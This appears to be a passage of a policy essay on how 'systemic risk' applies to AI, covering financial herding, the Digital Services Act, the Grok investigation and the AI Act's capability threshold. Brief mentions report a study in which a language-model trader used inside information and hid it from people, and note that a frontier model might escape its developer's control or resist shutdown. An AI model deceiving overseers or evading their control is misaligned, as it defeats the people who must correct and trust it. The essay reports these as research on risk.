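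Some of the Bank's later warnings are instead about investment in AI companies. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank's July 2026 assessment named a possible stock market bubble and the complex debts of AI companies, along with cyberattacks. If AI companies' shares collapsed, banks and pension funds could suffer even if every model worked perfectly. That would be a systemic risk in the oldest sense of the term, like the one from property in 2008, but we would learn little from it about how AI systems themselves fail.

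To track failures of AI systems, supervisors would need to know which model each firm uses for which decisions, which models share data or cloud services, and how long a firm could manage without them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, survey AI use every two years. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says that by 2024 the length of software task that leading models could complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, that length would grow about 64-fold from one survey to the next.

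### Many agents in one market

An AI agent can carry out a series of actions on its own, such as planning and executing trades. Testing one agent shows what it does when prices fall, but in the share example above, the size of the crash depended on what all the others did at the same time. With the same seller, the price fell 20 percent in one case and 2.9 percent in the other.

Direct evidence on markets full of language-model traders is still thin. In an April 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) described work on simulations to find when trading agents would "herd", meaning buy or sell together. The researchers may also test whether changing the agents' objectives would prevent this. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* identifies the partners in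 this work as the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. In the same article, Breeden said that investors currently used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Cecchetti and colleagues cite a single-agent experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues (2024) found that a language model acting as a trader could use inside information and then hide this from people. The finding also matters when many agents interact, because a supervisor who relies on the agents' own explanations may not notice that many of them are using the same forbidden information.

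Agents could also do harm by cooperating. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much). Herding and collusion require different remedies. Making agents more varied should reduce herding, but varied agents can still learn that they all earn more if none of them competes too hard.

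The committee's own assessment in November 2026 examined cases in which many agents respond to similar information or deal with each other across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A month earlier, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test for AI. These reports are signs of concern among people who know the markets well, but they do not measure the risk.

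### Four levels

Hacker and colleagues try to extend the financial idea to AI in general. They look for four signs that a risk is systemic: it affects a large part of a system, it does collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, the damage may be irreversible, and complex connections let it spread in ways that nobody can fully predict. An example of collective harm is ten hospitals failing on the same day, which leaves patients with nowhere to go, whereas the same failures on different days would only be a nuisance.

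They then distinguish four levels at which such a risk can appear. At the level of a *single model*, many organisations depend on the same model, so a bias in a leading language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the level of *several models*, different models fail together because they share training data or designs, or because they react to each other. This level covers herding traders, failures among interacting agents, and the measurements of correlated errors.

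The third level is the integration of *models and platforms*. An image model that produces sexual pictures of real people does some harm on its own, but on a social network it can do so at scale and the pictures can spread among users. Hacker and colleagues call the images that Grok produced on X a nearly perfect example. They also place at this level recommendation algorithms that create echo chambers by promoting whatever holds people's attention.

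The fourth is the integration of *models and institutions*, such as courts, police forces and banks. Their example is predictive policing, in which software trained on past crime records helps decide where to send officers. If the police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily in the past, the records will contain more crimes from those places, and the software will send officers back there. The new patrols then produce records that seem to confirm the prediction.

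The levels describe where a failure occurs, and the mechanisms describe how it spreads. The same mechanism can appear at more than one level, as feedback does in trading, on social networks and in policing. The levels can also overlap. If every police force in a country bought the same software, the risk would belong to both the first and fourth levels.

The scheme is useful because it directs attention away from the model. A developer can test a single model for bias, but only someone who can test two companies' models can see whether they fail together. How a police force uses its own predictions is visible mainly to the police. The connection with finance becomes weak at the fourth level, though, because predictive policing can be deeply unfair for decades while the police force goes on functioning. This counts as a breakdown only if treating people equally is part of a police force's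 purpose. That is a reasonable view, but it is a judgement about what the institution owes people, and a bank supervisor can identify a failed bank without making such a judgement.

### From a mechanism to a remedy

The best reason to keep to the financial meaning is that it helps people decide what to do. Once they know the mechanism behind a risk, they can estimate the risk and often use the estimate to work out how to reduce it. The hospitals are again an example.

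Splitting the ten hospitals evenly between two independent tools makes a total failure rarer but overwhelms the region more often. All ten hospitals fail together on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But the region can cope with only three hospitals in trouble, and one group of five or the other fails on about 2 percent of days, so the region is overwhelmed twice as often as with a single tool. With four independent tools, none used by more than three hospitals, it is overwhelmed less than once in four years. A more precise rule than "use more suppliers" is therefore that no tool should serve more hospitals than the rest of the region can cover.

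Buffers are a second remedy. A hospital whose nurses can sort patients by hand can keep working for a day without the tool, just as a bank with enough capital can absorb a bad loan. Cecchetti and colleagues think the existing tools of financial regulation probably suffice for AI, but authorities may have to recalibrate them, for example by requiring more capital and easily sold assets because withdrawals could happen faster.

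They also see a larger role for circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. In the share example, a halt after the second round of selling would limit the fall to 5.4 percent instead of 20 percent, as long as the agents did not behave the same way when trading reopened. One study they cite found that prices become much more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, so a badly designed circuit breaker can help cause the price movement it is meant to prevent.

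Limits on concentration are harder to impose, because the suppliers are mostly technology companies outside the reach of financial supervisors. Britain has a partial solution. Under its regime for "critical third parties", the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system, and the regulators can then oversee it. As of April 2026 the Treasury had designated none. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* quotes Meg Hillier, the chair of the parliamentary committee, complaining that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

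### Where the comparison with banks fails

These calculations depend on invented numbers. A bank supervisor can look up the loss and the capital at each step, but AI has no such balance sheets, and it is unclear what unit to use for a hospital's ability to withstand wrong advice. Hacker and colleagues add that financial markets have relatively well-defined rules on capital, whereas AI systems are more opaque and react to each other in ways that are harder to model.

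This is a serious objection to any precise figure for the risk, but a weaker objection to the approach. Authorities could collect simpler facts, such as how many hospitals use each tool, which cloud services the tools run on, and how many hours a hospital can work without them. Banking data were never complete either, since a record of debts does not show what frightened lenders will do.

A deeper difficulty is that society is not a single system with a clear point of collapse. A payment network either settles the day's payments or does not, and a group of hospitals has a limited number of beds. But people can disagree for years about whether public debate has broken down, and no measurement would settle the matter. Hacker and colleagues attribute a similar point about the AI Act to Kutterer and to Keller and colleagues, namely that the Act's systemic risks have more to do with precaution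 under uncertainty than with threats to the stability of a clearly defined system.

It is probably best to name the system at risk every time. "AI poses a systemic risk" is incomplete without that detail, while "a fault in this model could stop emergency care in this region" is specific enough to be true or false. Naming the system makes the term more precise but also narrower, and some people who worry about democracy or discrimination will find that it no longer covers their main concern.

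Slow harms also fall outside the financial meaning. If translators lose their jobs over ten years, or people gradually stop forming their own opinions, there may be no single moment when something fails. These harms could well be worse than a week of market turmoil. Supporters of the financial meaning can reply that a harm is just as important under another name, but in practice harms called "systemic risks" often get more money and attention.

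Slow and sudden harms also overlap, because a gradual loss of skill can make a sudden failure worse. The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours without AI. That decline did not cause a breakdown, but hospitals need skilled staff to keep working when a tool fails. If the staff at all ten hospitals slowly lose the ability to sort patients by hand, the number of failures stays at 0.1 a day, and nobody notices a change until the shared tool goes down.

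## The Digital Services Act: a list of harms without a definition

EU law contains three meanings of "systemic risk". In the 2010 regulation on financial oversight, it is a risk of disruption to the financial system. In the AI Act, it is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, requires the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks. It lists harms but doesn't define the term.

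The three laws cover banks, AI models and online services, where different things can go wrong. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, although the DSA is older.

### Which services, and which harms

Article 33 applies to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates these services as "very large", and there were 28 of them by the end of August 2026, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Companies usually report their own user numbers, and whether a service meets the threshold can depend on which users they count. The Commission's list of designated services shows the fashion retailer Zalando with 74.5 million monthly users in retail but 26.8 million for third-party content, which is well below the threshold.

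Each of these services must assess its systemic risks at least once a year. Article 34(1) names four categories:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

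Other laws define illegal content. The remaining categories also cover harm from legal content. A video about loneliness is legal, but a feed made up mostly of such videos could worsen a teenager's depression.

Article 34(2) requires providers to examine how the service works as well as what users post. They must look at their recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) and other relevant algorithms, their content moderation, their terms and conditions, their systems for selecting advertisements, and their handling of data. They must also consider whether people could manipulate the service, for instance with fake accounts.

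In November 2026, for example, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something. Someone who lingers on weight-loss videos may therefore keep getting them after pressing "not interested". One remedy the Commission suggests is to stop using viewing time as a signal. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

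### How the list differs from the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be able to spread down the value chain, from a model to the products that companies build on it. On a platform, risk spreads as users share content and algorithms amplify it. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) attributes this difference to the products and services that each law regulates, and argues that the effects on society can still be much the same. But the difference affects who can stop the harm. A platform can delete a faked picture or stop recommending it, while the provider of the image model is better placed to prevent people from making more.

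Some harms on the DSA's list can occur without spreading from one user to another. TikTok's feed could harm many of its 135.9 million EU users separately because they are all exposed to the same algorithm, much as unconnected banks can all be exposed to the same property market.

The DSA's extra duties also depend on a service's reach, while the AI Act's strictest rules depend mainly on a model's capability. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, because it had fewer than 45 million users. The extra duties lapsed four months later, without the site having to change its content. A general-purpose model can fall under the AI Act's strictest rules with very few customers, which Palumbo considers a significant difference between the regimes. A small site that specialises in faked nude pictures therefore escapes the DSA's extra duties, and a mediocre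 model with a hundred million users may escape the AI Act's strictest rules.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists four categories of systemic risk but does not limit providers to them, so other risks can count case by case. The AI Act defines systemic risk, but its definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which Palumbo argues makes it almost as open as the list. He concludes that the two notions of systemic risk may differ very little in practice.

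He is persuasive that the two laws protect nearly the same interests. But only the AI Act adds a condition about where the risk comes from. If a simple recommender system on a large platform shows fewer job advertisements to women, the DSA requires the platform to treat this as a possible effect on fundamental rights. The AI Act's definition would hardly cover it, because the harm has nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

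### A flexible law and its first chatbot

The main argument for a list of harms is that it doesn't depend on current technology. The DSA became law shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators did not have chatbots in mind. The Commission nevertheless designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) takes this as a sign that the law is technologically neutral, or at least that it can cover services that did not exist when it was drafted.

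The DSA's existing risk categories fit ChatGPT fairly well. Media pluralism, for example, depends partly on whether people still visit news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data-access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites.

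But the law is less flexible about which services it covers. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. It counts as a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU covers only the search function, and many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search.

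It is unclear how far the extra duties extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They think the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 requires a provider to assess. As of early November, the Commission had not published the decision. An equally popular chatbot without web access could give the same bad advice but would not count as a search engine.

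The DSA's extra duties also take effect late, because a service has to become popular before they apply, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance. For ChatGPT, the duties start in January 2027, more than four years after its release.

### Who decides what the list means?

According to Hacker and colleagues, critics of the DSA accept that an open list is flexible but worry that it leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. One of these critics, Griffin, argues that turning broad values into concrete measures necessarily involves both value judgments and power struggles among regulators, platforms, civil society and experts.

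Suppose that before an election a platform carries 1,000 false posts about voting and 100,000 legitimate ones. A strict filter would remove 900 of the false posts and 5,000 of the legitimate ones. A lenient filter would remove 600 of the false posts and 1,000 of the legitimate ones. The strict filter would therefore remove 300 more false posts, but also 4,000 more legitimate ones. Article 34 lists risks to both elections and freedom of expression but does not rank them, so somebody has to decide which filter is better.

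A definition would not settle this either, since the AI Act has one and the drafters of the Code of Practice still had to choose which risks every provider must assess. Griffin's argument therefore counts less against lists than against leaving disputes about values to risk assessment. Defenders of the DSA can add that outside auditors check the assessments and that independent researchers can request data to test them. The Commission must also be able to defend its decisions in court.

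These checks limit bargaining but do not prevent pressure on the Commission. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario raise a different problem, which is that disciplines disagree over how to describe systemic risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, they call this the "convergence problem", and it affects both platforms and regulators, because neither has a sound basis for preferring one account to another. To study videos about eating disorders, for example, a computer scientist might set up test accounts and count how often the videos appear. A psychologist might follow a group of teenagers for a year, and a lawyer might ask whether the feed violates the rights of the child. The computer scientist could find a serious problem and the psychologist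 no measurable effect, without either having made a mistake.

A regulator does not always need a complete account of the harm. In the TikTok case, an engineer can check whether viewing time counts for more than the "not interested" button, whatever psychologists conclude about the average teenager. The law also requires narrower judgments, such as whether the company assessed the risk diligently and took reasonable measures. Doing without a complete account is much harder for civic discourse, where researchers disagree about what a healthy debate would look like.

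Over time, shared evidence may also narrow the range of reasonable answers. In November 2025, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its first report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Platforms can learn from such a report which risks others have found, but it cannot standardize their methods.

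### When a model sits inside a platform

A chatbot on a social network can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act, and Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicate work. According to Palumbo, a provider that embeds a model in a very large platform or search engine and complies with the DSA's rules on systemic risk is presumed to have also met the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The presumption no longer holds if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. He cites the Imagine feature on Instagram and Facebook as a product where the two laws overlap.

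Palumbo sees the recital as evidence that the two concepts of systemic risk are similar. This reading is fair for risks such as harm to minors, but the exception for other risks suggests that legislators did not expect the two laws to cover all the same risks.

The exception is probably important for the most advanced models. A platform might assess whether its chatbot gives dangerous health advice, but it would not normally test whether the underlying model can break into a bank's network or resist being shut down. Its assessment would also provide little information about other companies' products that use the same model. OpenAI could therefore hardly rely on an assessment of ChatGPT's search function to meet all its duties as the model's provider.

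The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, changed who supervises these products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive competence over two kinds of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and those integrated into very large platforms or search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

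CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for AI systems under certain product safety laws, some high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. National authorities supervise these, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. A national authority would therefore still supervise a border agency's software even if the developer had built it on its own general-purpose model.

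The Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforces both the AI Act's rules for models and the DSA's rules for very large services, so it can examine the model, the chatbot and the platform together. This should make it harder for a company to present its chatbot as a separate product under one law and as part of the platform under the other. The duties under the two laws remain separate, though, and Mondaq warns that they do not correspond neatly.

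### The investigation of X over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs by typing a short instruction. Vergnolle estimates that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026.

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to well-being, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also checking whether X carried out a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform and sent the report to the Commission. SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). At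 the same time, the Commission widened an older investigation into X's recommender systems.

The harm easily fits the list, but it is less clear whether Grok belongs to the service that X has to assess. Hacker and colleagues identify this as a central question about the DSA: which system does a "systemic" risk concern? Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. After studying the legal and technical links between Grok and X, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

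If she is right, X missed a risk that it was clearly responsible for assessing. If Grok is instead outside the platform, the presumption in Recital 118 should not help Grok's provider, because the presumption covers only models embedded in a platform.

One of X's reports did consider child sexual abuse material in general, calling it a "highly adversarial area" but still rating its spread a "low risk item". Loi and colleagues' point about incompatible methods is a weak excuse here, since nobody disputes that the material is illegal or harmful. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission cannot enforce the rules in this case, it will do no better with disinformation or addictive design.

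The investigation has not yet produced a result. The European Commission's enforcement list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no preliminary findings on Grok, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as open on 3 December. The €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 was for deceptive design, opaque advertising and poor access to data for researchers. That fine led to the plan for changes at X that the Commission accepted in July 2026, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *EU-Verfahren* (2026).

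Cases under the DSA often move slowly. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 cases with preliminary findings of a violation but only three companies fined. The Commission says it has to prove its cases carefully and wants better services more than fines.

Without waiting for the outcome, legislators used the Digital Omnibus on AI to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which the Commission had not proposed, took effect on 2 December 2026. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writes that the Parliament and the member states added it because of Grok, although the DSA and other laws already covered part of the problem.

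Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones. The ban does reach tools outside the very large platforms, and regulators can apply it without showing that a risk is systemic. But it covers only one kind of content. If X adds a feature that is harmful in a new way, the Commission will again depend on X's own risk assessment to learn of the danger before users do.

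## Can only the most advanced models pose systemic risk?

The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Digital Services Act has no such condition, so the Commission can investigate Grok's sexualised images under that law without establishing how advanced the model behind them was.

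The other meanings of "systemic risk" do not require a model to be among the most advanced. Finance-inspired research uses the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as an example, although it involved no AI. The International AI Safety Report's footnote mentions "highly capable" AI, which is a lower bar. Translators, for example, could lose work to a model several years old.

Whether the AI Act is right to be stricter depends partly on what "specific to" means and partly on which models actually do harm.

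### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read the phrase. On one, which might be called the *category* reading, a risk is systemic only if less advanced models don't pose that kind of risk at all. Hardly any risk would qualify. Older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers that legislators wrote the rules to address.

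On the *level* reading, a familiar kind of risk qualifies if the most advanced models pose markedly more of it. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so the comparison is possible in principle. Suppose an older model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would harm 10,000 people, and a new model raises the chance to 5 in 1,000. The expected number of victims per year rises from 10 to 50, so the risk is specific to the new model. Now suppose the older model causes employers to reject 5,000 people unfairly each year, and the new one 5,100. This risk would not qualify because the models barely differ, even though it harms far more people than the expected number of attack victims.

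On the *shared-capability* reading, the risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if older models can do it too. This reading would include large-scale discrimination and invented facts, and would exclude little except harms unrelated to what a model can do, such as a power cut at a shared data centre.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The shared-capability reading fits badly with Article 51, which relies on benchmarks and training compute to identify high-impact capabilities, because it is obvious without a benchmark whether a model can write text. The Code of Practice also lists narrower skills, such as offensive hacking.

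Finally, Hacker and colleagues cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which they read as assuming that high-impact capabilities do not include generic generative techniques. Neither paragraph mentions such techniques. Paragraph 34 allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. Paragraph 35 lists information that would support this argument, such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and the tools the model is expected to use.

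However, paragraph 34 indirectly supports their conclusion. If writing text were a high-impact capability, even a mediocre model would have it, so proof that the model was mediocre would not be evidence about its risks.

Paragraph 5 of the Commission's guidelines describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", whereas the Act refers to the models' capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

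The Commission also rejects Hacker and colleagues' argument about advanced models with near-perfect safeguards. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, so safeguards are no reason to remove it from the category. Anyone applying the level reading should therefore probably compare what models could do without their safeguards.

Even then, nobody has said how large the difference in risk between models must be. Presumably a fivefold increase is enough and a 2 percent increase is not, but many real cases will fall in between.

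### When a better model comes along

If only the most advanced models are classified as posing systemic risk, a model can lose that classification when better ones come out, even though its risks and uses have not changed. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". For example, a hospital chain might build its note-taking software on the best model available. A year later, that model is no longer among the most advanced, but the hospitals still use the same software, with the same flaws, on the same number of patients.

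In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. When a provider contests the classification, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring these capabilities by combining a model's scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one number and comparing it to a reference model's score. They use GPT-4o as the reference in their example, and recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the models every six months.

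Suppose model A scores 70 when its provider notifies the Commission, and the reference model scores 68. Two years later, another company notifies the Commission of model B, which also scores 70, but the reference model now scores 90. B's provider has a good argument that B does not belong in the systemic-risk category, although A entered it with the same score.

However, A does not automatically lose its systemic-risk classification. The guidelines' section on classification has no rule that removes a model once others overtake it. The compute used to train A cannot fall, so the legal presumption based on compute still applies. If the Commission itself designated A, the provider might cite the newer models when asking for a reassessment, but the Commission does not have to agree.

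While A remains in the category, its provider must assess and reduce A's systemic risks throughout the model's "lifecycle", which runs from the start of the main training run through its time on the market. Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, cited this coverage when defending the Act's ability to keep up with AI.

At least as the Commission applies the Act, the moving target is therefore less of a problem for older models already in the category than Hacker and colleagues suggest, and mainly affects new models that only match earlier leading ones. A could keep its duties while B, which is just as capable and perhaps more widely used, would not be subject to them. The Commission can reverse its decision on B if the facts change substantially, or designate B later under separate criteria.

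Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. A model that was among the best in 2024 may therefore be well behind newer models by the time its provider has to meet the duties in full.

Hacker and colleagues also point out that if progress stalls and a dozen models score within a point or two of each other, it becomes unclear which are the "most advanced".

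A moving standard has some merit, because the danger from a fixed set of capabilities can fall as people adapt. According to Mondaq, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos partly to give cybersecurity systems time to catch up. Once defenders have used such a model to find and fix the flaws it can detect, it is less useful to an attacker.

But this works only where people can adapt. A faked nude photograph is just as humiliating after a better image model appears, and instructions for making a pathogen still work. The Digital Services Act handles change better, because a site such as Stripchat loses its designation when it has too few users. Having fewer users also limits how many people the site's risks can reach. By contrast, the release of a better model may not change how many people are exposed to the old one.

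### Harm from models behind the frontier

Nudification, the use of AI to make people in photographs appear naked, is the clearest evidence against the AI Act's assumption that only the most advanced models pose systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite several studies of nudification with image models that were not at the frontier. Such models can still fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, since the guidelines count text-to-image models as general-purpose if their training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the systemic-risk category.

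The Grok case shows how large this kind of harm can become on a platform, but it doesn't show how capable an image model has to be to cause it.

Hacker and colleagues also mention ageing AI in banks, which fails repeatedly because of accumulated shortcuts in its software. These failures are a good example of how old technology can be dangerous, but much banking software is not a general-purpose model, so the example may be of little use in deciding where the Act should draw the line between general-purpose models.

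Vanschoren argues that a model can be behind the frontier on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he does not name one that proved this dangerous. He would add tests for specific harms to tests of capability. To limit the cost, developers would run the most demanding harm tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. His summary of the Act's definition of systemic risk omits the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which are the main obstacle to treating a model behind the frontier as a systemic risk.

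Some evidence points the other way. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which three underlying factors explained 97 percent of the variation in models' capabilities. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a model that is mediocre overall is unlikely to be excellent at hacking. But that research tested knowledge, reasoning and programming, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that programming tests would not effectively assess skill in biology.

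For some harms, better models are safer. Hacker and colleagues report one study in which GPT-3.5 invented information 40 percent of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 did so 29 percent of the time. Both models are now old, but other studies they cite also find that larger and newer models do this less often. Hacker and colleagues also point out that a better model may be more convincing when it is wrong. If, hypothetically, readers believed half of GPT-3.5's errors and 80 percent of GPT-4's, they would be misled by 20 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and about 23 percent of GPT-4's. The better model would then do slightly more harm per answer, but the difference would be too small to make the risk specific to that model.

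The evidence on bias is mixed. In some model families, implicit bias seems to increase with size, while certain training methods can reduce explicit bias in large models. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that discrimination is a systemic risk linked to the most advanced models, partly because people use these models more widely and trust them more. This reasoning is in tension with their own account of the Act, because wide use is not a capability and the most popular model at a given moment may not be the most advanced.

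Open-weight models complicate the comparison further, because their developers have repeatedly matched what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with only the internet, 8 with the best open-weight model and 25 with the newest closed model. A year later, 25 can do it with the best open-weight model and 30 with the newest closed model. The danger has grown a great deal, because anyone can now run a model as capable as last year's newest closed model without safeguards. Yet the gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk from 17 percentage points to 5. On the level reading, the risk has become less specific to the most advanced models even as it has become more widespread.

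### What the newest models add

The case for focusing on the most advanced models is strongest in cybersecurity. A Mondaq article describes claims that people without formal security training used Claude Mythos to find software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If so, the model gave non-experts abilities they had lacked, as well as making experts faster. However, the article is a legal commentary that relies largely on Anthropic's account of its own product, and it does not compare the results with those of an older model.

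The attack on Hugging Face shows that such abilities can do damage outside a laboratory. It does not show that an older model would have failed, though models from two or three years earlier probably could not have done the same.

The case of biological weapons is harder for outsiders to judge. Hacker and colleagues treat it as the main example of the level reading. They say that old and new models might both help an attacker, but that the risk is systemic if the new ones help significantly more. Vanschoren notes that Anthropic's safety levels include measures to stop its models from helping with such weapons. A company's precautions are evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but they don't show how much more dangerous its latest model is than earlier ones.

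Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that a frontier model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Someone might steal it, or it might escape its developer's control. The company might use it internally for months to speed up its own research, with less and less human oversight. These risks don't depend on how many customers the model has. They are also most serious at the frontier, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is available to everyone.

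Virkkunen likewise said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security. This claim is about the amount of risk, so it fits the level reading. It could be true even if older models also cause a great deal of harm.

### A choice about whom to regulate

One can defend the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models as a sensible use of limited resources, without claiming that other models pose no systemic risk. A tax office might likewise audit only the largest companies because its inspectors recover the most money there, even if small companies sometimes cheat too. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities is expensive, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had only a few companies in mind, and regulators know least about the newest models.

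Other rules can deal with harms from simpler models. For example, the ban on nudification tools applies regardless of how advanced the model is. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it covers companies that sell AI systems for nudification, companies that sell systems without reasonable measures to prevent it, and those who use AI systems for it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues provide some support for treating the limit as a policy choice. They offer a way to measure capability, but they leave the authority that enforces the Act to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. That choice determines how far down the capability ranking the duties apply.

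The weakness of this defence is that the Act presents the limit as a fact about which models pose systemic risk. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Under the guidelines, a provider can therefore show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. This is like concluding that a company is honest about its taxes because it is small. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may limit the duties to certain models, but want the Act to keep this limit separate from the definition of systemic risk.

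The legislators were not entirely consistent about the premise either. Under the same recital, a model should also count if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. The Commission summarises the category as the "most advanced or most impactful" models.

Under this second route, the Commission could designate a model with unremarkable capabilities because a hundred million people use it. Its provider must then assess systemic risks, but Article 3(65) defines those risks as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which the model may not have. Unless the Commission reads "specific to" more loosely for such a model, the provider has very little to assess.

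### What evidence would settle the empirical question

Experiments can show whether a particular risk is much greater with the newest models, though legislators would still have to decide whom to regulate. Researchers could give the same dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, to four groups of people: one with only the internet, one with an older model, one with the best open-weight model and one with the newest model. They would have to remove the safeguards from all the models, or they might measure how often the models refuse rather than what they can do. If the group with the newest model did much better than the others, that would support the Act's approach for that risk. If the group with the older model did almost as well, the risk would not be specific to the newest models.

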